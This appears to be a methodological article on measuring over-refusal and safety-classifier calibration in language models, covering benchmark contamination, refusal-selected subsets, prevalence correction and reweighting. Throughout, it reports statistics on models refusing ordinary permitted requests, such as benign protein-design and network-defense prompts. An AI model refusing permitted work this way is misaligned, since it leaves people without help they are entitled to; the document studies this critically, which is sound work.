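To estimate how many harmful prompts remain in the benign set after the vote, Cui and colleagues assume 1,000 rewritten prompts, 10% of them harmful. Their moderators pass 96% of safe prompts and wrongly pass 16% of harmful ones. The benign set would then contain 900 × 0.96 = 864 safe prompts and 100 × 0.16 = 16 harmful ones, so 16 / 880 = 1.8% of it would be harmful.

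Even a share this small can distort a measured over-refusal rate, because over-refusal rates can be just as small. Suppose a model refuses 1% of benign prompts and every harmful one. On these 880 prompts, it would refuse about 8.6 benign prompts and 16 harmful ones, for a measured over-refusal rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. About 65% of the refusals counted as mistakes would be correct. A second model that refused the same 1% of benign prompts but answered every harmful one would have a measured rate of 0.98% and look much better.

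The 1.8% is uncertain because it relies on a test of 100 prompts. The percentages reported for that test imply that 25 prompts were harmful and that the moderators passed four of them. The 95% interval for the share of harmful prompts they pass is therefore about 6% to 35%, which puts contamination between 0.7% and 3.9%. The test may also overstate the moderators' accuracy, since the "true" label was the majority of five votes and one of those votes was theirs. Cui and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of prompts were harmful before moderation, yet a quarter of the 100 they drew at random were harmful. If that share were typical, contamination would be 5.3%. A quarter may be too high, though, because three of the five votes came from hired workers who called more than a fifth of the safe prompts harmful.

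Some scores suggest that the benign set contains fewer mislabeled prompts, or less harmful ones. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, an early 2024 model, refused 0.9% of the full benign set and 62% of the separate harmful set. If 1.8% of the benign set were as harmful as the harmful set, those prompts alone should have produced a refusal rate of 1.1%. Al Hasan and Biswas report a rate of only 0.17% for Qwen-2.5-32B, although the model gave no unsafe answers to OR-Bench's harmful prompts. It may have answered the mislabeled prompts safely instead of refusing them. Either way, the difference between a refusal rate of 1% and one of 2% on the full set could come entirely from how two models treat mislabeled prompts.

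### What selecting on refusal does to the hard subset

Recent models refused few of the 80,000 prompts, so Cui and colleagues made a harder and cheaper test by keeping only prompts that at least three large models had refused. They give six examples of the models they used, including Llama-2-70B, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-turbo-0125. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores below are historical.

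| Model | Full set | Hard subset | Named as a selecting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 34.7% | 57.4% | No |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.5% | 87.4% | No |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | Yes |
| Mistral-medium | 2.6% | 13.9% | No |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 0.9% | 12.7% | Yes |

All the rates rise on the hard subset, but not by the same factor. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused nearly four times as many prompts as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but far fewer than Opus on the hard subset. Mistral-medium and Llama-3-70B had similar rates on the full set, but Llama-3-70B, which helped to select the hard subset, refused almost three times as much of it. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the hard subset may explain why Llama-2-70B's refusal rate overtook those of the smaller Llama-2 models. They describe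 the hard scores as amplified and the full set as closer to normal use, although the full set also consists of prompts written to provoke refusals.

Keeping only the prompts that a model refused can also concentrate mislabeled prompts, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than benign ones. This filter multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts divided by its rate on benign ones. For the model that refuses all harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones, the odds rise by a factor of 100, from 16:864 to 1,600:864, and the harmful share rises from 1.8% to 65%. At 1.8% contamination, the full benign set would contain about 1,460 harmful prompts, more than the 1,319 prompts in the entire hard subset.

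A second screening could remove harmful prompts mislabelled as benign. According to the appendix of *OR-Bench*, two experts checked all 1,319 prompts, and at least one flagged 38 (2.9%). On further review, Cui and colleagues considered most of the 38 challenging but safe and about nine debatable. They removed none, partly because there were so few. By their count, selecting prompts that models had refused barely raised the share of harmful ones.

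An outside check found far more mislabelled prompts. For *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts relabelled 150 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and 150 from its harmful set. *DDOR* reports that OR-Bench had labelled 28.28% of the truly harmful prompts as benign and 7.84% of the truly benign ones as harmful. The only whole numbers that fit these rates imply that 56 of the 150 hard "benign" prompts, or 37%, were harmful. One example the paper gives is "How can illicit funds be made to appear legitimate in financial records?"

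Sampling error can't explain the gap between 2.9% and 37%, since the 95% interval for the second figure is about 30% to 45%. The two groups probably applied different policies. Cui and colleagues call a refusal unjustified whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. For instance, they kept a request to make a self-defense tool at home because a model could suggest a mild pepper spray. Few prompts count as harmful under that rule, since a model can say something safe about almost anything. Zhou and colleagues have their automated moderators assess the user's intent and the likely consequences, and their experts may have reasoned the same way. Each group also had a reason to prefer its answer, as one was defending its own dataset and the other was promoting a replacement.

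The disagreement changes what newer scores mean. On the hard subset, Zhou and colleagues measured refusal rates of 66.2% for GPT-5, 52.4% for GPT-5-mini and 29.4% for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B. If 2.9% of the prompts are harmful and GPT-5 refuses all of those, its over-refusal rate on the rest is 65%. If 37% are harmful and it refuses all of those, the rate is 46%, and more than half of its refusals are correct. At 37%, DeepSeek-V3.1 must also be answering some of the harmful prompts, because it refuses only 29.4% of the set.

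### Searching near the refusal boundary

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of OR-Bench is too easy because many of its prompts resemble plainly benign ones in a model's internal representations. The paper introduces MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages and 12 categories, built by searching for prompts near the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers.

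MORBench starts as OR-Bench does, using Mixtral to write harmful seeds and then rewrite them as candidate prompts. It next collects "anchor" prompts that passed moderation but that several models refused. It runs the anchors and a set of harmful prompts through a target model, records the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, and reduces those states to a few dimensions. Subtracting the average harmful state from the average anchor state gives a direction **v**. Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between **v** and the shift from its seed's state to its own. After a moderation step like OR-Bench's, the 100 highest-scoring prompts in each language and category go into the set for that model, and MORBench combines the sets for several models.

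A candidate prompt can be selected without having been refused, but it has to differ from its seed in roughly the same direction as prompts that models did refuse. Prompts outside the top 100 are never selected, so reweighting can't recover the refusal rate for the whole pool.

The method may not find many refusals either. When Zhou and colleagues used it to generate 2,400 prompts for each of three newer open models, the models refused only 1.2% to 2.2% of them. One possible reason is that the score is a cosine, which measures direction but not distance. A candidate that has moved far past the boundary into harmless territory therefore scores as high as one that stopped near it.

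Zhou and colleagues select directly on the tested model's refusals. They take a prompt the model refused and delete parts until they reach a minimal fragment that still triggers a refusal, such as "create misleading". Another model then writes prompts that contain two such fragments but have a harmless purpose, like a magic show. Two moderator models score each prompt for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep those that average between 1.5 and 3.5, which removes plainly harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. GPT-5 refused 73.1% of the set built for it from OR-Bench.

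Building prompts around a model's own refusals is a good way to find faults to repair, but the resulting refusal rate depends heavily on the search. For Qwen3-30B, the rate was 29.6% with one fragment per prompt and 37.9% with two. Each model also gets different prompts, so the rates are not directly comparable across models. Over-refusal rates can also vary widely between methods. The open model gpt-oss-20b refused 2.2% of the prompts generated by the MORBench method, 69.8% of OR-Bench's hard subset and 76.6% of the prompts built around its own refusals.

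### Prompts gathered without looking at refusals

XSTest, the earliest of these test suites, contains 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts cover ten types, including words with two meanings ("How do I kill a Python process?"), figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. XSTest selects prompts for their wording rather than for any model's response, so no model gains an advantage from a vote or a refusal filter. Its results are still weak evidence about ordinary traffic, and it has become too easy for many models. Cui and colleagues note that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the safe prompts. A model that refuses none of the 250 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2% on prompts of this kind.

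The denominators of published XSTest scores also need checking. Every XSTest rate in Al Hasan and Biswas's results table is a multiple of 1/450, which suggests that they divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, correcting the denominators would raise Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.22% to 7.6% and DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate from 12.4% to 28%, close to its 29.7% on OR-Bench.

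Real requests are a better guide to how refusals harm users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer networks. The prompts count as legitimate because they came from the competition, without a vote on their wording. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with equivalent meaning. Scale AI's summary of the study gives refusal rates of 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

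These rates apply to requests from people defending networks in a contest, which would be far rarer in a general chatbot's benign traffic. As with the stated reasons in CB-Bench, the model can't verify who is asking, so a developer whose policy considers only the text might regard some of the refusals as correct. Refusals were more frequent when the user claimed to have authorization. The researchers suggest that models treat such justifications as suspicious. This is plausible, but people may also be more likely to justify requests that they expect a model to refuse.

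*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls for wording by dividing its 141 biology prompts into 47 groups of three, each setting nearly the same protein-design task for different targets. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated organism. The labels come from fixed rules applied to public databases, so no model's verdict or refusal affects which prompts are included.

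They ran 19 models in May 2026 and report refusal rates on identical prompts from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A difference that large is strong evidence that the models, as deployed, behave differently. But the range pools all three versions of the prompts, so it isn't a range of over-refusal rates. On the benign prompts alone, refusal rates run from 0% to 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them, GPT-5.5 57.9% and Grok 4.20 3.0%. The panel doesn't include Anthropic's Fable models or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5.

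The refusal rate on benign prompts also depends on the mix of tasks. Across the four Anthropic models, it was 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure, 83.6% for designing enzymes and 100% for improving stability. A laboratory that mainly predicts structures would see a refusal rate far below the models' overall rate of 43.8% on benign prompts.

The paper defines refusal in two ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dual-use prompts, the refusal rate is 9.0% under the first definition and 17.0% under the second.

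Weidener and colleagues argue that a single refusal rate is a poor way to rank models, and they propose Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones. The result depends on which prompts count as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 when the dual-use prompts are counted as harmful, but 0.92 when they are replaced by a separate set of 15 prompts that openly ask for help causing harm. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so the developer may have intended the model to answer them, and a low J on them isn't necessarily a fault.

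### Do safer models over-refuse more?

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the hard benign ones. They concluded that, for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models, and concluded instead that the two failures are effectively independent.

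The hard subset does not explain the disagreement. Only Cui and colleagues' correlation uses that subset, but the rank correlation is again about 0.89 for the 20 models with published results on the full benign set.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the figures. A model that refuses more harmful prompts complies with fewer, so the correlation of 0.89 becomes −0.89 when stated in terms of compliance. The two papers also use different coefficients. A rank correlation considers only the order of the models, while Pearson's correlation, which Al Hasan and Biswas use, measures how closely the values follow a straight line. Computing both from the published tables gives:

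| Over-refusal against compliance with harmful prompts | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, full set, 20 models | −0.89 | −0.58 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, OR-Bench, 22 models listed | −0.31 | −0.02 |

The last figure, the published Pearson correlation of −0.032, depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B had high rates of both failures and refused almost four times as many benign prompts as any other model. Without it, the correlation is −0.38. Even with it included, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the published figure doesn't establish that the two failure rates are independent.

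The studies also tested different kinds of models. Cui and colleagues tested mainly well-known families, several of which were proprietary, from the cautious Claude models to the permissive Mistral models. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open-weight models, many of them small or built for a particular region.

The two papers differ most importantly in what they count as unsafe. Cui and colleagues treat any answer to a harmful prompt as acceptance, even if its content is safe, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas count only answers with harmful content. A model that responds to harmful prompts with safe information therefore looks unsafe only by the first measure. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 9.0% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts by the first measure and complied harmfully with 0.46% by the second. When both variables in a correlation are refusal rates, a model's general readiness to refuse raises both, so a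 strong correlation is almost guaranteed unless the models differ greatly in how well they recognise harm.

Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Random measurement error pulls correlations toward zero, so the true relationship may be stronger than the one they found.

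RefusalBench provides another check, using newer models and prompts that nobody selected by refusal. Across its 19 models, the rank correlation between refusing benign prompts and refusing the 15 openly harmful ones is about 0.82, or about 0.75 with only one of the four Anthropic models included. In these samples, then, models that refuse more harmful prompts tend to refuse more benign ones. But a model can refuse most harmful prompts without refusing many benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused all of the openly harmful prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, while Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3% of the openly harmful prompts and 0.4% of the benign ones. Over-refusal can also increase with no measured gain. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusal of benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusal of dual-use and openly harmful prompts stayed at 100%.

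### Adjusting for the mix of harmful and benign prompts

Comparing refusal rates between groups of prompts raises a similar problem. If a test set contains more harmful prompts about one demographic group than about another, a model will refuse more prompts about the first group even if it treats both alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by taking the model's refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts about a group and averaging them using the mix in the whole benchmark:

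adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | group, t) × P(t)

Here *t* is either harmful or benign. They define the gap Δ as the observed refusal rate minus the adjusted one. With only two classes, this simplifies to:

Δ = (harmful share in the group − harmful share overall) × (refusal rate on the group's harmful prompts − refusal rate on its benign ones)

For example, if 53% of the prompts about a group are harmful, compared with 50% overall, and the model refuses harmful prompts about that group 40 percentage points more often than benign ones, the gap is 1.2 points. The gaps on ToxiGen are small because about half of its prompts are harmful overall and this share varies little between groups. Al Hasan and Biswas report gaps of up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken-7B. Their detailed table includes the 1.16 gap, for prompts about physical disability, but no gap above 0.88 for Teuken,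 so the 2.16 figure needs checking.

The table's caption describes a positive gap as "over-protection" of a group, which the formula doesn't support. Δ measures how much of the observed refusal rate comes from the mix of prompts. A model could refuse every benign prompt about one group and none about another, and both gaps would still be zero if each group had the same harmful share as the benchmark. To find out whether a model over-refuses prompts about a group, an evaluator has to directly compare refusal rates on benign prompts that are similarly difficult for each group. The adjustment can't ensure similar difficulty, because it treats all benign prompts as alike.

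## Reading calibration when the share of harmful prompts was fixed in advance

Researchers use "calibration" for two different properties of safety systems. The first applies to guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or responses and usually assign each a probability of harm. A guard model is calibrated if about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.90 are harmful. A chatbot's refusal carries no probability, so people who call refusals well calibrated mean that the chatbot refuses the right prompts. In this second sense, Weidener and colleagues call Grok 4.20 the best-calibrated model in their biology benchmark because it refused dual-use prompts 78.7 percentage points more often than benign ones. For Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything, the difference was 3.8 points.

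In many benchmarks, half the prompts are harmful because the designers chose that ratio. Fixing the ratio changes what a guard's probabilities mean but doesn't affect the difference between two refusal rates, while filtering for clear cases distorts both.

### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a guard's confidence with its accuracy. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

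ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Confidence usually means the probability the guard assigns to its verdict, so a 0.10 probability of harm counts as 0.90 confidence in "benign". The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the probability of harm the guard assigns and *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. Lower is better for both measures.

Neither ECE nor the Brier score is easy to interpret when harm is rare. A guard that gave every prompt in the worked example's population a 0.02 probability of harm would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.02, even though its scores would not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An evaluator should therefore compare a guard's Brier score with the score of this constant guess.

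Positive predictive value, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, treats all flags alike, whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* works through the example of a heart-rhythm test with 79% sensitivity and 79.5% specificity. Among 1,000 people, 84 of whom have the condition, the test gives 66 true positives and 188 false positives, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 26%. If half the people in the sample had the condition, the same test would have a PPV of 79%.

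### Correcting a score for prevalence

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a prompt with a particular score is harmful:

odds of harm = prior odds × P(score | harmful) / P(score | benign)

The prior odds are the number of harmful prompts divided by the number of benign ones. Write this equation once for the benchmark and once for deployment. If the last ratio is the same in both, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

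deployment odds = benchmark odds × (deployment prior odds ÷ benchmark prior odds)

Suppose a guard is calibrated on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, and it gives a prompt a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The benchmark's prior odds are 1, while in a population where 2% of prompts are harmful, the prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1/49. Multiplying the score's odds by 1/49 gives corrected odds of 9/49, a probability of about 0.155. A prompt needs a benchmark score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being harmful in this population.

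Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derive the formula in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They explicitly assume that whoever built the first dataset chose examples only by their class, so that the mix within each class stays the same.

The correction adds a constant, here −3.89, to the log odds. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a classifier, divides the log odds by a fitted number. This can reduce overconfidence, but it always leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50, and the correct value in this population is 0.02. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested both approaches on 30 medical imaging tasks. Calibration error generally grew as the class shares moved away from the balanced development data, and temperature scaling didn't prevent this. Adding a constant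 and reweighting the classes to match deployment kept the error close to zero. However, the largest class in their most extreme test had ten times as many cases as the smallest, and a 2% prevalence means a ratio of 49.

An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can try to estimate it from unlabeled traffic. Saerens and colleagues start from the benchmark's prevalence, correct every score, take the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate settles. In a simulation with a classifier trained on balanced data, their method estimated a true prevalence of 10% as 14.7%. The older alternative, which uses the same algebra as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gave 18.1%. Both erred toward the training data's 50% prevalence, which is worrying when harm is rare. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the iterative method is guaranteed to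 reach the true prevalence only if the classifier is already fully calibrated.

### How clear cases break the correction

Suppose a simple guard can only flag a prompt or pass it. In the worked population, it flags 90% of the plainly harmful prompts, 30% of the subtly harmful ones, 10% of the benign but alarming ones and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. It flags 1,295 prompts in total, of which 900 (69.5%) are harmful. Of the 98,705 prompts it passes, 1,100 (1.1%) are harmful.

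Three evaluators each build a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful and use it to assign a probability of harm to each verdict. They then apply the prevalence correction.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Probability of harm on the benchmark | After correction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random harmful, random benign | Flag | 99.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| | Pass | 35.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
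| Plainly harmful, random benign | Flag | 99.6% | 82% | 69.5% |
| | Pass | 9.1% | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| Plainly harmful, alarming benign | Flag | 90% | 15.5% | 69.5% |
| | Pass | 10% | 0.23% | 1.1% |

The correction gives the right probabilities for the first benchmark, whose designer sampled at random within each class. The second benchmark's harmful half contains only plainly harmful prompts, so the corrected probability is too high for flagged prompts and too low for passed ones. The evaluator would have to halve the odds of harm for flagged prompts and multiply them by 5.5 for passed ones, which no single shift can do. An operator relying on this benchmark would expect about 200 harmful prompts among those the guard passed, when there are 1,100.

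The third benchmark gives the same 0.90 as the example above, and the correction again reduces it to 0.155. But the true value is 0.695, because most benign traffic is much easier to recognise than the alarming prompts in the benchmark. Here both corrected probabilities are too low, by different factors, and the uncorrected 0.90 is closer to the true value for flagged prompts.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a more flexible method for such cases. It divides each class into hidden subclasses and uses unlabeled data to estimate how their shares have changed. The strata of the worked population match these subclasses well. But the method assumes that only the shares change, so we shouldn't expect it to recover subtly harmful prompts if the benchmark never included any.

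### What studies of guard models have measured

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard calibration and is now mainly of historical interest. It tested nine guards on 12 datasets. For prompts, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.4% for WildGuard on SimpleSafetyTests to 68.1% for the original Llama Guard on HarmBench. WildGuard had the lowest average, 14.4%. Most guards were overconfident.

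The share of harmful prompts varied widely between datasets, from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. On an entirely harmful set, a guard that called everything harmful with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero. The share of harmful prompts therefore affects how recalibration methods compare. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked best for prompts. This method runs the guard on an input without content, such as a single space, and divides each verdict's probability on a prompt by the same verdict's probability on that input. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 for every prompt. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where 31% of prompts are harmful. Where harm is rare, the prevalence correction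 would instead lower the odds of harm.

The average improvement for some other guards depends on the same two datasets. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 2's average prompt ECE from 22.9% to 20.0% over all seven prompt sets, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.0% when the two sets with only harmful prompts are excluded. Excluding them also makes Llama Guard 3's average slightly worse after calibration instead of slightly better. Temperature scaling, fitted on XSTest, reduced the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, but it changed the average for prompts by at most 2.2 points.

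Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, avoids differences in prevalence between datasets by drawing about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks. Hu tested six general-purpose models as moderators and four dedicated guards, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on benign items and 0.368 overall. If 2% of items were harmful and the mix within each class stayed the same, its overall ECE would rise to about 0.72. Overall ECE for OLMo-2-7B, which tends to miss harm, would fall from 0.127 to about 0.06.

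Temperature scaling cut the six general-purpose models' expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on different halves of the same balanced collection, so the corrected probabilities apply where half of the content is harmful. Predictive values also depend on the share of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65.5% of harmful items and 4.8% of benign ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 93% on balanced data but 22% when 2% of items are harmful. The positive predictive value for a chatbot could well be higher, since these benchmarks include benign items chosen to look harmful.

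*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a newer guard that makes its assumption about prevalence explicit. It estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common. An operator who knew the real prior odds could multiply the ratio by them instead, although the researchers point out that these odds are often unknown. In a comparison of 13 guards that included Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. Each guard's average again combines datasets with different prevalences. Granite Guardian 2B, for example, had an ECE of 65% on a set containing only harmless prompts and 5% on a set with both safe and unsafe responses.

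Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced ECE for Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on the BeaverTails benchmark. Their ECE was still above 0.2.

### Recalibrating a judge in a new domain

Recalibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language-model judges for the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including math, code and reading comprehension. In the main experiment, they fitted a recalibration formula in one domain and applied it in another, for 448 combinations of judge and domain pair. None of the domains concerned safety, but a developer who calibrates a judge on a benchmark and then uses it on live traffic faces the same problem.

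Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and a constant to the log odds, made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new domain made it worse in 9%, and lowered the average score from 0.414 to about 0.243. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the 16 labels mostly helped by keeping the judges from being confidently wrong.

Afrin and Shihab also tested Saerens and colleagues' prevalence correction. On constructed data where only the class shares changed, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real changes of domain, it made the score worse in 49% of transfers. The score worsened by 0.023 on average, which is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the correction helped. Domains differ in more than their share of correct answers, and benchmarks likewise differ from traffic in other ways besides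 the share of harmful prompts.

Labels from the target population are therefore more useful than a formula carried over from a benchmark, but 16 labels would rarely be enough for a guard model. If 2% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 16 has a 72% chance of containing no harmful prompts.

### What Youden's J escapes

Youden's J, here the flag rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones, stays the same when the ratio of harmful to benign prompts changes. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing judges partly for this reason. It also argues that J shows how well a judge preserves real differences between models. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the measured difference in their harmful compliance rates equals J times the true difference.

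Prevalence still matters when choosing a guard. Hu calculates the average loss per item as (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the prevalence and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. On Hu's data, Qwen2.5-32B has a higher J than OLMo-2-7B (0.73 versus 0.36). But at 2% prevalence, with both errors weighted equally, Qwen's loss is 0.184 and OLMo's is 0.107. A guard that never flagged anything would have a J of zero and a loss of only 0.02. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, all three have a loss of about 0.20.

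J also offers no protection against the spectrum effect. The simple guard described above has these values:

| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | J |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Random sample | 0.45 |
| Plain only | Random sample | 0.90 |
| Plain only | Alarming only | 0.80 |
| Subtle only | Alarming only | 0.20 |

All four values describe the same guard and would stay the same at any prevalence.

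## Reweighting a finished evaluation set to a target population

An evaluator with a finished test set often can't start again, because expert labels are expensive or because someone else ran the test. If the set contains every kind of prompt in the target population but in the wrong proportions, weighting the prompts can correct the rates. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose features that could affect both a prompt's selection and the model's response.
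2. Estimate how common each combination of features is in the target population.
3. Weight each prompt by its kind's share of the target divided by that kind's share of the set.
4. Check that the set contains enough prompts of every kind.
5. Calculate the weighted rates.
6. Report the uncertainty, including the uncertainty from step 2.

Like Bareinboim and colleagues' formula, reweighting requires that refusal be independent of selection into the evaluation set among prompts with the same features, and that the set and the target population overlap in those features.

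### Choosing features and measuring their mix

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for variables associated with a model's errors. If their distribution differs between the test data and the target population, the unweighted performance estimate is biased. For refusal rates, a likely modifier is how openly a prompt states its purpose. The evaluator can ignore a feature unrelated to refusal, even if its distribution in the evaluation set differs from the target's.

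Features should describe the prompt as it was before the model responded. Mathur and Shpitser exclude variables that the treatment affects, because adjusting for them is unnecessary and can add bias. By the same reasoning, response length and whether the user rephrased the request after a refusal are bad features.

Evaluators can also use text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that corrections built on such representations miss any information that the representation loses or that was never in the text. A model's refusal can depend only on what the model receives, so missing outside context, such as the user's job, matters more for judging harm than for predicting refusal.

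People usually have to review a random sample of the target population to measure its mix of prompts. In the example population, a sample of 2,000 prompts would contain about 40 harmful ones, about 30 of them subtle.

### Three ways to calculate the rate

Suppose a finished set contains 250 prompts from each of the four strata in the worked example, and the model refuses prompts from each stratum at that stratum's true rate.

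| Stratum | Share of target | Share of set | Weight | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.5% | 25% | 0.02 | 98% |
| Subtly harmful | 1.5% | 25% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Benign, alarming in wording | 3% | 25% | 0.12 | 20% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 25% | 3.8 | 0.2% |

Without weights, the set gives a refusal rate of 40%, a harmful compliance rate of 31% and an over-refusal rate of 10%. The true figures are 1.88%, 45.5% and 0.81%.

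**Standardisation** averages the refusal rates of the strata using the target's mix:

rate = Σ p_target(c) × r(c)

Here *r(c)* is the refusal rate among the set's prompts with features *c*. The sum is 0.005 × 98% + 0.015 × 40% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 1.88%. Al Hasan and Biswas's adjustment for demographic groups is the same calculation with true harmfulness as the only feature.

**Inverse-probability weighting** works on individual prompts. With *yᵢ* = 1 if the model refused prompt *i* and 0 if it didn't:

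rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = p_target(cᵢ) / p_set(cᵢ)

If the prompts were sampled from the target population, these weights are proportional to one over each prompt's sampling probability. Many benchmark prompts were written for the benchmark, so they have no sampling probability. In that case, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from target prompts, then weight each benchmark prompt by the classifier's odds that it came from the target population, rescaled for the sizes of the two samples. If the prompts are grouped into a few strata and the weights are calculated from the counts in each, the result is identical to standardisation.

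*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) also divides each weight by the probability that a rater completed the rating, since crowdworkers may skip disturbing content. The same correction works when the judge declined to grade some responses. If it graded only half the responses in a stratum, each graded response would count double. The correction assumes that, within a stratum, whether the judge grades a response doesn't depend on what the verdict would have been.

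**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two methods. The evaluator trains a model *m(c)* to predict refusal from the features, averages its predictions over a sample of the target, and then corrects them using the weighted prediction errors in the test set:

rate = (1/n_target) Σ m(cⱼ) + (1/n_set) Σ wᵢ [yᵢ − m(cᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the target sample and the second over the test set. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose the predictions depend only on true harmfulness, at 69% for every harmful prompt and 10.1% for every benign one. Their average over the target is 11.3%. With the correct weights, the second term is −9.4 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 1.88%. If the predictions are right for each stratum but the weights adjust only the share of harmful prompts, the errors average zero and the estimate is again 1.88%. With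 those weights and the predictions based only on harmfulness, the estimate stays at 11.3%.

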